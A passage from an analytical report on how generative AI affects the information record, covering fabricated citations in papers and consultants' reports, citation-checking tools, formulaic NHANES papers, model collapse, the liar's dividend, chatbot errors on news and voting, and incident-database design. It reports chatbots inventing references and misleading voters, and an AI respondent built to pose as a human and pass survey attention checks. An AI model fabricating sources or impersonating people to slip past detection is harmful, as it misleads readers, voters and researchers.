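Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeras, which attach a real work's subject to invented authors and a changed title or venue. Two of these had the correct identifier for the work they distorted. One of the two cited a real paper called "Self-Refine" but gave the wrong authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A tool that only looked up the identifier would have passed it.

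Current citation-checking tools are not accurate enough to use on their own. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which had problems. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
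|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 49% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 52% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 61% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 25% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 72% |

At these rates, if 0.3% of a literature's references were fake, RefChecker would flag about half of all references, and more than 99% of its flags would be false. HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 100%, which makes the denominator of the correction formula negative, so a count based on it could not be corrected. The test was small, though, with references from only three documents, and a "problem" could be as minor as a wrong identifier.

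There are two ways around this. Naddaf and Quill's colleagues used software only to choose what to check by hand, which removes false alarms but leaves an unknown number of misses. Zhao and colleagues used a baseline in place of the specificity figure. The rate at which the software failed to find matches before chatbots existed is, in effect, its false alarm rate. The second method works only while that rate stays the same, but it has the advantage of measuring the rate on the same kind of document.

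### Reliance on fabricated references

Researchers know much less about the effects of fake references after publication. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references from first posting to journal publication, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references survived. Topaz's team found that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. These figures show that fake references persist, which makes it possible for people to rely on them, but a reference can remain in a paper for years without anyone using it.

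Zhao and colleagues come closer to measuring damage to the record by using Google Scholar, which creates an entry for a work when other papers cite it, even if the work itself can't be found. They found a growing number of references that matched no real publication but already had such an entry. Some authors are probably copying fakes from each other, and others may have got the same fake from the same chatbot. The entries make later checks harder because someone who looks up the fake will find a record of it.

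The University of Eastern Finland also reports, without giving numbers, that other articles have cited some of the fabrications and that some appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatment. The risk is greater than if the fabrications were spread evenly across article types, because review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other types.

Even a count of copied references would mix trivial cases with serious ones. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called *The Lancet* audit "simplistic" because it didn't separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from background references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Two former editors of medical journals argued in the same issue of *The Lancet* that any paper with a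 hallucinated reference should be retracted. Topaz would instead correct papers with one or two incidental fakes.

Hosseini's objection is a good one if the aim is to measure damage to conclusions, but even an incidental fake reference is a reason to doubt that a paper's authors read what they cite. He also thinks that citing real references for claims they don't support is a bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues agree that such citations are more common and harder to detect, but none of the audits counts them.

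### Formulaic papers from public health data

A body of evidence can also fill up with papers that cite real references and use real data. The clearest example involves the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), for which the US government interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years. Anyone can download the data, and free software makes it easy to test whether any of hundreds of measurements is correlated with a given illness.

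Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that did this with one factor and one condition at a time, and found 341. Researchers published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

Chance produces some of the impressive results in such papers. By the usual standard, a finding is "significant" if a pattern at least as strong would appear less than 5% of the time when there was no real connection. Somebody who tests 100 irrelevant factors should therefore expect about five significant findings. Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence when there are more tests. But if 28 teams each publish one test, no team has any reason to apply the correction.

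Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each linked depression to a different factor, such as vitamin C, muscle mass or poor dental health, and corrected the results for multiple testing as if they were 28 tests in a single study. Only 13 of the 28 findings were still significant.

The other 15 claims may still be true, since failing the correction means only that the evidence is weak. The true number of tests is probably higher than 28, because researchers seldom publish tests that find nothing, and each unpublished test is another chance for a fluke. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, 10 used only some of the available years, mostly without explaining why, which suggests that some researchers chose data to fit the result they wanted.

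*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 36 health datasets. It used publications from 2014 to 2022 to forecast how many papers would use each dataset if earlier trends continued. For nine datasets, including NHANES and UK Biobank, the number of papers was well above the forecast. Together, these nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than expected. That total had tripled since 2022, while the number of genomics papers, used as a comparison, had grown by 40%. Titles had also become more alike. Among papers using one database of US death records, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%.

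The figure of 11,577 counts all the extra papers, including some that are surely fine. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* comes closer to measuring waste by counting NHANES papers that test the same factor against the same condition as another paper. These rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, a 17-fold increase, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

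These studies measure how much weak or repetitive material a reader has to get through. They do not measure falsehood the way a check on references does, and the researchers infer AI use from the timing and speed of production rather than measuring it directly. The weak material is already harming honest researchers. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers have stopped considering studies based only on NHANES data, which excludes careful work too.

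### AI-assisted writing in science

Estimates of AI use are far higher than estimates of falsehood. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that 89% of biomedical papers in December 2025 contained some AI-assisted writing.

Their method uses words that chatbots favour. From 2018 to 2022, the share of abstracts containing the word "these" rose slowly, and on that trend it would have reached 33% by December 2025. The actual share was 50%. The extra 17 points are a minimum for AI use. But a third of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so the better minimum is

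(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25%

This is the same detector correction, with the word as the detector and 33% as its false alarm rate. The formula generously assumes that the word catches every AI-assisted abstract. Holzwarth and colleagues combined many such words to get the highest estimate they reliably could. In simulations, where they knew the right answer, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

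*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 and 87% from the first half of 2026 were written with such assistance. The 2025 figure could be up to 26 points higher under different assumptions about how vocabulary would have changed without AI.

In the earlier and better-known study, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) compared word frequencies in 15 million abstracts. They estimated that AI had processed 13.5% of those from 2024, a figure they always described as a minimum. The newer method gives 31% for 2024 abstracts in a somewhat different collection.

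A weakness of all these methods is that people may start using the words that chatbots overuse in their own unaided writing, or learn to avoid them. This matters more the further the forecast extends past 2022.

None of these figures measures damage. If nine in ten biomedical papers involve AI and about one in 277 has a detectably fabricated reference, most AI-assisted papers have no such reference. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate AI use in 2025 at 37% for mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest of the world, which suggests that many authors use AI to write in a foreign language. An incident database that counted AI-written text as contamination would mostly record this kind of language help.

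### Wikipedia and new web pages

Studies of reference works and the web also mostly measure AI use. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two detectors on English articles created in August 2024. The detectors were set to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, and they flagged about 5% of the new ones. If they catch 90% of AI-generated articles and still wrongly flag 1% of the rest, the actual share is about 4.5%. The flagged articles tended to be lower in quality and have fewer references, and some were self-promotion. But the study didn't count false statements, and Wikipedia's editors may since have deleted or repaired many of the articles.

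Estimates of how much of the web is AI-written depend heavily on what counts as an AI-written page. In *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*, the search marketing company Ahrefs (2025) examined 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025. Nearly three-quarters contained some AI text, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, Graphite (2025), another marketing company, classified an article as AI-generated if its detector attributed more than half the text to AI. By that standard, about half of new English-language articles were AI-generated by late 2024.

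Graphite's detector wrongly flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT. That error rate would make a study of something rare unreliable, but it only lowers Graphite's estimate of the AI-generated share of articles from 50% to about 48%. The difference between what people publish and what people read matters more. Graphite also found that AI-generated articles made up only about 14% of those that ranked in Google's results. Most of the AI-generated articles that don't rank may have hardly any readers, so people would rarely rely on them, whatever mistakes they contain.

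### Surveys

Opinion polls and much of social science depend on people who answer questionnaires online for small payments. Researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch bots and people who aren't reading.

In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood reports that an AI respondent he built passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials. It kept a consistent persona, gave answers that suited its supposed age and education, and imitated human typing and mouse movements. He also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

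The number is small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a three-point lead is 48 people, so 52 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. A reader who sees only which candidate is ahead would still be misled.

Westwood's study shows that AI respondents can pass attention checks, but it doesn't measure how many survey responses now come from AI. Attention checks can't measure that share either. A check that catches 0.2% of AI respondents, but also fails a few per cent of real people because they are bored or distracted, is worse than chance at detecting AI. If a survey removes everyone who fails such a check, it ends up with a slightly higher share of AI respondents than it started with.

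### Model collapse

AI companies train their models on the web and on scientific papers, so AI-written text in those sources may also affect later models. One possible effect is model collapse, in which models degrade because they train on the output of earlier models.

Models trained on other models' output get worse mainly because rare things get lost. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 in a collection of human writing is about some obscure craft. A model that has learned the collection perfectly writes 1,000 sentences, and a second model trains only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the craft is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In that case, the second model learns nothing about the craft and can't pass it on. Each further generation can lose more and can't recover what earlier ones lost. Errors in what each model learns also add up.

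*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) popularized the idea that models degrade when trained on other models' output. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But the researchers replaced all or nearly all of the human text each time, and when they kept a tenth of it, the models got only slightly worse.

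Later work has concentrated on the difference between replacing training data and adding to it, because new web pages don't generally replace the old ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared the two. In a simple mathematical model, if each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the output is added to all the earlier data, including the original human data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value (the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on). The paper's experiments with text, images and molecules showed the same pattern.

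That is reassuring about outright collapse, but less so about quality. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed that if a fixed share of the training data is synthetic, even one part in 1,000, adding more data can eventually stop improving the model. This result, too, is for a simplified model, and it assumes that nobody filters or corrects the synthetic text. AI companies do both, and they now deliberately train on a good deal of synthetic data.

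Adding human-written data to a model's training data largely prevents model collapse, but it does not remove false statements. Zhao and colleagues point out that AI models train on open-access papers that now contain invented references, and may learn to repeat those references. A model could do this without showing any sign of collapse, even if nearly all its other training data was true and written by people.

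## Has AI eroded trust in information, and how could that be shown?

Nobody has shown that AI has lowered people's trust in information overall. Experiments have found narrower effects, such as that politicians can gain support by calling true stories fake and that warnings about AI can make people doubt real videos. But trust in the news had fallen a long way in some countries before chatbots existed, and AI systems sometimes leave people better informed.

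### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a source, and trustworthiness is how reliable the source is. As the example of Elsevier's journals showed, a fall in trust is damage only if the source deserved the trust, so a survey that measures only trust can't show whether there was damage.

Some people probably trust AI itself too much. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. AI summaries contain a fair number of errors, so it would be better if these people trusted them less.

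A better test is to show people a mixture of true and false stories and ask which they believe. Signal detection theory, which researchers first used to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, then separates two things: how well people tell true from false, and how willing they are to believe stories in general. The measure of ability is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of true stories believed) − z(share of false stories believed)

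Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. General scepticism is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed, so it is positive when people lean towards disbelief.

Suppose a group believes 80% of true stories and 40% of false ones. The table shows two ways these percentages might change, using invented numbers.

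| | True stories believed | False stories believed | d′ | Scepticism | Average belief, if half the stories are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 60% |
| More sceptical | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 40% |
| Less able to tell | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 50% |

A survey of average belief would show a bigger drop in the group that became more sceptical, even though only the other group got worse at telling true from false.

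Greater scepticism can still be harmful. Most news stories that people see are probably true. If 95 in every 100 are, people judge 79 of the 100 correctly before the change, by believing 76 true stories and rejecting 3 false ones. After they become more sceptical, they judge only 61 correctly, because they reject one more false story but also 19 more true ones. A full test of damage to trust must therefore measure both d′ and the level of scepticism, and estimate how much of what people see is true.

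### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a person gains by claiming that true evidence against them is fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five survey experiments with a total of 15,287 American adults to test whether politicians gain from such claims.

Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about it, and 3,467 watched a video. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, written by the researchers, that dismissed the story as fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then answered questions such as whether they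 would vote for the politician or defend them against critics.

Among people who had read about the scandal, the statement about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the one about opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a claim that the story was fake. Even people from the other party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician.

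Video was much harder to dismiss. Two experiments tested both versions of the statement against video, and support rose in only one of these four tests, by 0.14 standard deviations. This is less reassuring now, because the last data are from November 2022, before most people could easily make realistic fake video. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments, which were less than two years apart. As more people learn how easy it is to fake a video, more of them may believe a politician who says that a real one is fake.

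It is less clear that AI contributes much to the dividend. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of fakery with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention fake news. The claim of fakery did better than the apology, but its lead over the plain denial was only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Politicians were denying true stories long before deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may work better now than they used to, but their experiment couldn't test this.

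The effect on belief was also mixed. Three experiments found no clear change in whether people believed the scandal. A later one asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who thought so fell from 44% to about 35%. The politicians had said them, so this drop was a loss of knowledge. But no participants saw a false scandal, so the results can't show whether they became worse at telling true from false or just more doubtful in general.

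Schiff and colleagues had also expected the claims to reduce trust in the media, but they found no effect compared with giving no response. Only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no response trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. Reading one statement once is also a weak test of an effect that is supposed to build up through repetition.

### Warnings and labels

Warning people about AI can reduce their belief in real material. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning made people more likely to think a video was fake, even when it was real. It didn't improve their ability to tell fake videos from real ones, which signal detection theory measures as d′.

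Labels seem to have a similar effect. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Labels may still be worth having, since people may want to know how a text was made, but these labels didn't help readers tell which headlines were true.

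Doubt can also have better consequences. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which some readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung took a quiz on telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. The quiz was hard, and it lowered readers' trust in the news, including in the Süddeutsche itself. But these readers then visited the newspaper's website about 2.5% more often. One explanation is that people value a source they consider fairly reliable more when everything else looks doubtful. A survey of trust would have counted the quiz as harmful, even though it increased visits to a well-regarded newspaper.

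### Trends in trust

The Reuters Institute at Oxford University surveys online news readers each year for its *Digital News Report*. In the 2025 edition, which covered 48 countries and territories, 40% of respondents said they trusted most news most of the time. The figure had been the same for three years, roughly the period in which hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots. It was four points lower than in 2021, but most of that fall came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

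In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully and accurately was 72% in 1976, 32% in 2016 and 28% in 2025, the lowest figure Gallup had recorded. Most of the decline had happened by 2016, so something other than generative AI caused it.

Neither trend shows whether AI has affected trust. Without AI, trust might have risen after the pandemic, so a flat trend could hide some damage. Or AI might have had no effect, and American trust might have fallen for political reasons. Differences between countries don't help much either. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, trust in the news was 67% in Finland and 22% in Hungary, though people in both countries can use much the same chatbots.

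To attribute a change in trust to AI, researchers need a group that was less exposed to it but otherwise similar. Italy came close to providing one when its data protection authority got ChatGPT blocked in spring 2023, but the block lasted only about a month. A better opportunity might come when a company launches a product in some regions before others. Researchers could compare how trust changed in each region if they started surveying before the launch. They would also have to ask about particular true and false claims, because a general question about trust wouldn't show whether the change was for the worse.

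### What AI assistants tell people

Another approach is to test the assistants themselves. This measures how trustworthy they are, and shows roughly how much people ought to trust them.

For the EBU's study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%. The most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, was with sources, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%, so the 45% figure isn't the share of answers that were false. Gemini raised the overall rate considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others.

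The rate also depends on the questions. Not counting problems with sources, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup and in 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. The second question would be hard for a journalist too. Because nobody rated human answers to the same questions, the study can't show whether a person would have learned more from a search engine or a newspaper.

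In the BBC's research, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. If they do, an assistant that misquotes an accurate broadcaster harms shared knowledge by reducing trust in a source that deserves it. People don't predict their own behaviour very reliably, but an experiment could easily test whether they respond this way.

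Voting information is easier to check than news, because a registration deadline is either right or wrong. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that deadlines, polling places and rules on postal votes differ between US states and often between counties, so an answer that is correct for one voter may cause another to miss the deadline.

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example by making them turn up on the wrong day. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that part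 of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, according to McQue's report for the US public broadcaster NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The nonprofit said it had got similar results from the ordinary website.

The average of 13.9% is a rate for test questions, not for voters. If far more people ask ChatGPT than Claude, the typical voter's chance of a wrong answer would be closer to ChatGPT's one in ten.

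Other tests in 2026 produced higher figures. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a study by the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (September 2026) cites another study, which found that nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. These figures don't form a trend, because the researchers asked different questions and counted different faults. Counting incomplete answers as faults, for instance, is a much stricter standard than counting only wrong ones.

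Washington Post reporters asked six chatbots for more than 3,000 voter guides, covering addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. According to Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, the chatbots often went wrong because they cited inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-made. So false material on the web can affect voters who never visit the page it came from.

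It is also hard to tell whether assistants are getting better. When the BBC repeated its own earlier test, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. But NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year before (The Next Web, *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, 2026). Much of that rise came from chatbots answering questions they used to refuse. The chatbots gave no answer to 31% of prompts in 2024 but answered all of them in 2025. Among the answers they gave, the share with false claims rose less, from about 26% to 35%. The BBC and NewsGuard results could both be right, because NewsGuard builds its prompts around known falsehoods, whereas the BBC mostly asks ordinary questions about the news.

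### The sceptical case

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that people worry too much about AI-generated misinformation. In their view, generative AI makes false content easier to produce, but supply never limited its influence. Most people see little of it, and those who seek it out could already find plenty. More realistic fakes may not add much influence either, because a simple lie or a real photograph with a false caption often works well enough. They also doubt that personalised propaganda will have much effect, since the evidence that tailoring a message makes it much more persuasive is weak.

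Evidence from elections mostly supports them. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined political uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. Half of these uses, such as a candidate using AI to translate a speech, had no deceptive purpose. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones fairly cheaply without AI. The collection includes only cases somebody noticed, so it can't rule out more successful fakes that nobody detected. But if deepfakes had swung several elections, there would probably be some sign of it.

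The sceptics' argument applies less well to mistakes by AI assistants. Simon and colleagues were mainly concerned with false content that has to compete for people's attention, and most of it fails to get any. But a voter who asks a chatbot for the registration deadline already wants the answer and will probably act on it. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, which Schaul and Duncan cite, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information.

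The argument also doesn't rule out harm from people doubting what they see and read. If false content such as deepfakes rarely persuades anyone, but people constantly hear that it is everywhere, the warnings might do more damage than the content.

### Evidence of benefit

AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Participants then had a three-round written conversation with the model GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds by answering their particular reasons. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with people who had chatted with the model about something else, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

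The researchers also checked whether the model was simply making people doubt everything. When participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, the conversation did not reduce their belief in it. This suggests that people got better at telling true from false. The liar's dividend experiments lack this sort of evidence.

Rand told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the models are persuasive because they "come up with facts or factual claims" and explain things clearly. This ability could presumably mislead people too, since a false claim may also be persuasive, particularly if the listener can't check it. Rand also found a chatbot useful before a school board election, when he gave it an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidates were closest to his views. Few voters would watch the whole forum, so even an imperfect summary may leave them better informed.

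Assistants also compare well with the alternatives in some direct tests. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. A search engine mainly finds pages that match the question, so a question with a false premise may well lead to pages that repeat it.

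For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But they sometimes gave outdated figures as current, or described rules that apply in only one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Together with the earlier tests, these results suggest that assistants are fairly good at rejecting well-known falsehoods and worse at routine local details, which are harder to find and change more often.

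### What a net figure would require

Measuring AI's net effect on what people know requires comparing its error rate with that of the sources they would otherwise have used. Suppose 100,000 voters ask a chatbot how to vote, and it misleads 5.9% of them, or 5,900 people. If 8% would have got the rules wrong by using a search engine or asking a friend, the chatbot has reduced the number misled by 2,100. If only 3% would have got them wrong, it has misled an extra 2,900. Nobody seems to have measured how often voters who use chatbots would have got the rules wrong without them.

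A net benefit would also hide some individual losses. Some of the 5,900 would have got the rules right without the chatbot, and an incident record would still need to include them even if the chatbot helped other people.

A randomised trial is the obvious way to measure how people would do without AI assistants. Researchers could give some people an assistant and ask others to manage without one for several months, then test everyone on a mixture of true and false claims. The claims would need to cover the topics people actually ask about, in realistic proportions. A trial using only famous conspiracy theories would probably make assistants look more helpful than they are, while one using only county registration deadlines would make them look less helpful.

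Even a good trial of this kind would miss the most diffuse effects. People without a chatbot still read websites that AI has filled with mistakes and hear politicians dismiss real recordings as fake. If this lowers everyone's trust equally, the two groups in the trial will look the same, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that AI had no effect. To detect such effects, they would have to compare whole towns, countries or online platforms with different amounts of exposure to AI. That takes far more people and money, and gets harder every year as places with little AI become scarce.

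## How could a harm spread over many events be entered in a record?

An effect that shows up only when researchers compare whole towns has no obvious place in a database of events. Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) have struggled for years with milder versions of this problem. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes the kinds that were hardest to file.

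In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor could write one entry for the whole scandal, but that would hide how many families were harmed. Writing one entry per family would hide the common cause of the harm.

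Other failures repeat. If a chatbot has millions of users, even a small chance that it invents something will affect thousands of them in much the same way. Sometimes the harm is to society and no particular person has clearly suffered, as when YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Editors also often lack the facts. A company may have them but not publish them, or nobody may have them, because the logs are gone or because the question is what would have happened without the AI.

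The main remedy for repetition is to file further events as "variants" of a known incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If the system kept misidentifying Palestinians, editors couldn't process every case separately, so they would file later cases under the first. In the paper's proposed notation, AIID:1193.2 would be a variant of the Deloitte incident. The AI Incident Database doesn't require press coverage for variants, so editors could include cases that journalists ignore.

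Annotators using one of the taxonomies that AIID hosts deal with uncertain facts by marking each label as "known" or "potential" and giving their reasons. Paeth and colleagues offer less guidance on harm to society. AIID includes cases of such harm, but they are perhaps the hardest to analyse or compare with others.

Variants suit fabricated citations badly because they group events by AI system, while a fabricated footnote in a government report affects readers the same way whichever chatbot invented it. Fabricated citations from two consultancies that used different chatbots don't count as variants, and outsiders often don't know which chatbot a firm used. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to use a looser "related incident" link in that case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or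 many as an open question.

### Three kinds of record

It could be both, if a database had more than one kind of record.

A single-event record covers one document, such as Deloitte's Australian report. AIID and most other databases work this way.

A series record has one entry for a recurring fault and lists the events that belong to it. Similarly, DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, already requires firms to add together related IT incidents that share a root cause. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, borrowed this idea for a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten incidents. In one, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. The images qualified only when counted together. The shared cause can be technical,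 a matter of the model's capabilities, or contextual. Incidents in which consultants didn't check AI-written references presumably share a contextual cause, even if the chatbots differ.

Gomez and colleagues use "standing condition" for a mild harm that continuously affects a large population, with no clear start or end, such as the gradual erosion of information integrity. A record of a standing condition contains no events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that slowly accumulating harms such as dependency rarely produce a separate event to report.

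If an alert is triggered by the presence of harm, an ongoing harm will keep it on permanently, and people will learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest watching for an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution. Banks do this with fraud. They expect some losses, compare them with a baseline, and escalate when the losses exceed a tolerance.

To measure a standing condition, someone has to choose the question in advance. Mengesha and colleagues recommend a standard form for it: how many harmful events happen in a given period among a given group exposed to a given risk? Here the question might be how many of the reports consultants write for a government each year cite a work that doesn't exist.

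Suppose, as a hypothetical example, auditors check a random sample of 400 such reports from 2019 and find 2 with an invented source, then check 400 from 2026 and find 14, a rise from 0.5% to 3.5%. If the government had set a tolerance of 1%, or 4 in 400, the 2026 result would trigger an inquiry, even if no newspaper had mentioned any of the 14. The tolerance shouldn't be much lower, because even at the 2019 rate, about one sample in 20 would exceed 1% by chance, with five or more bad reports.

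The table shows how each kind of record might describe fabricated citations in government reports.

| Field | Single event: Deloitte's Australian report | Series: consultants' reports with invented sources | Standing condition: all consultants' reports to one government (invented numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was damaged | The reference list and the summary of a court case | Each report, listed by name | The reliability of reference lists in general |
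| Baseline | The same report after a proper check, with no invented works | Known cases per year before chatbots | 2 in 400 reports |
| Contamination share | Roughly 14 of 141 references | A share for each report, but none for consultants' reports as a whole | 14 in 400 reports |
| Downstream use | ACOSS's appeal to the minister; other uses unknown | Every document that cites a report in the series, counted once | Documents that cite the 14 reports |
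| Reversibility | Easy for the official copy, hard for copies elsewhere | The number of reports that nobody can now correct or trace | Whether the share falls again after firms start checking |
| Repair | Corrected versions in October 2025 and February 2026 | A date and a correction for each report | New checking rules and their starting date |
| Confidence that AI was the cause | High, because Deloitte said so | "Known" or "potential" for each report | Moderate for the rise, low for any one report |

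The contamination share depends on the unit counted. According to *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*, the original report listed 141 sources, and only 127 appear in the corrected version. The difference of 14 is about 10% of the original list, but Deloitte may have removed some real works along with the fakes, and counting distinct works instead of footnotes would give a different share. The field needs a numerator, a denominator and a note of what was counted in each.

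Reversibility also needs more than a yes-or-no entry. Gomez and colleagues divide it into four steps: containing the damage, regaining control, restoring the technical state and restoring the state of society. The department restored the technical state when it put a corrected file online, but it could do much less about people who had already downloaded the old one.

The repair field should have a date because its contents quickly become outdated. When Fortune wrote about Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador in November 2025, the provincial government had not publicly addressed the problem. A series record would have shown the case as open.

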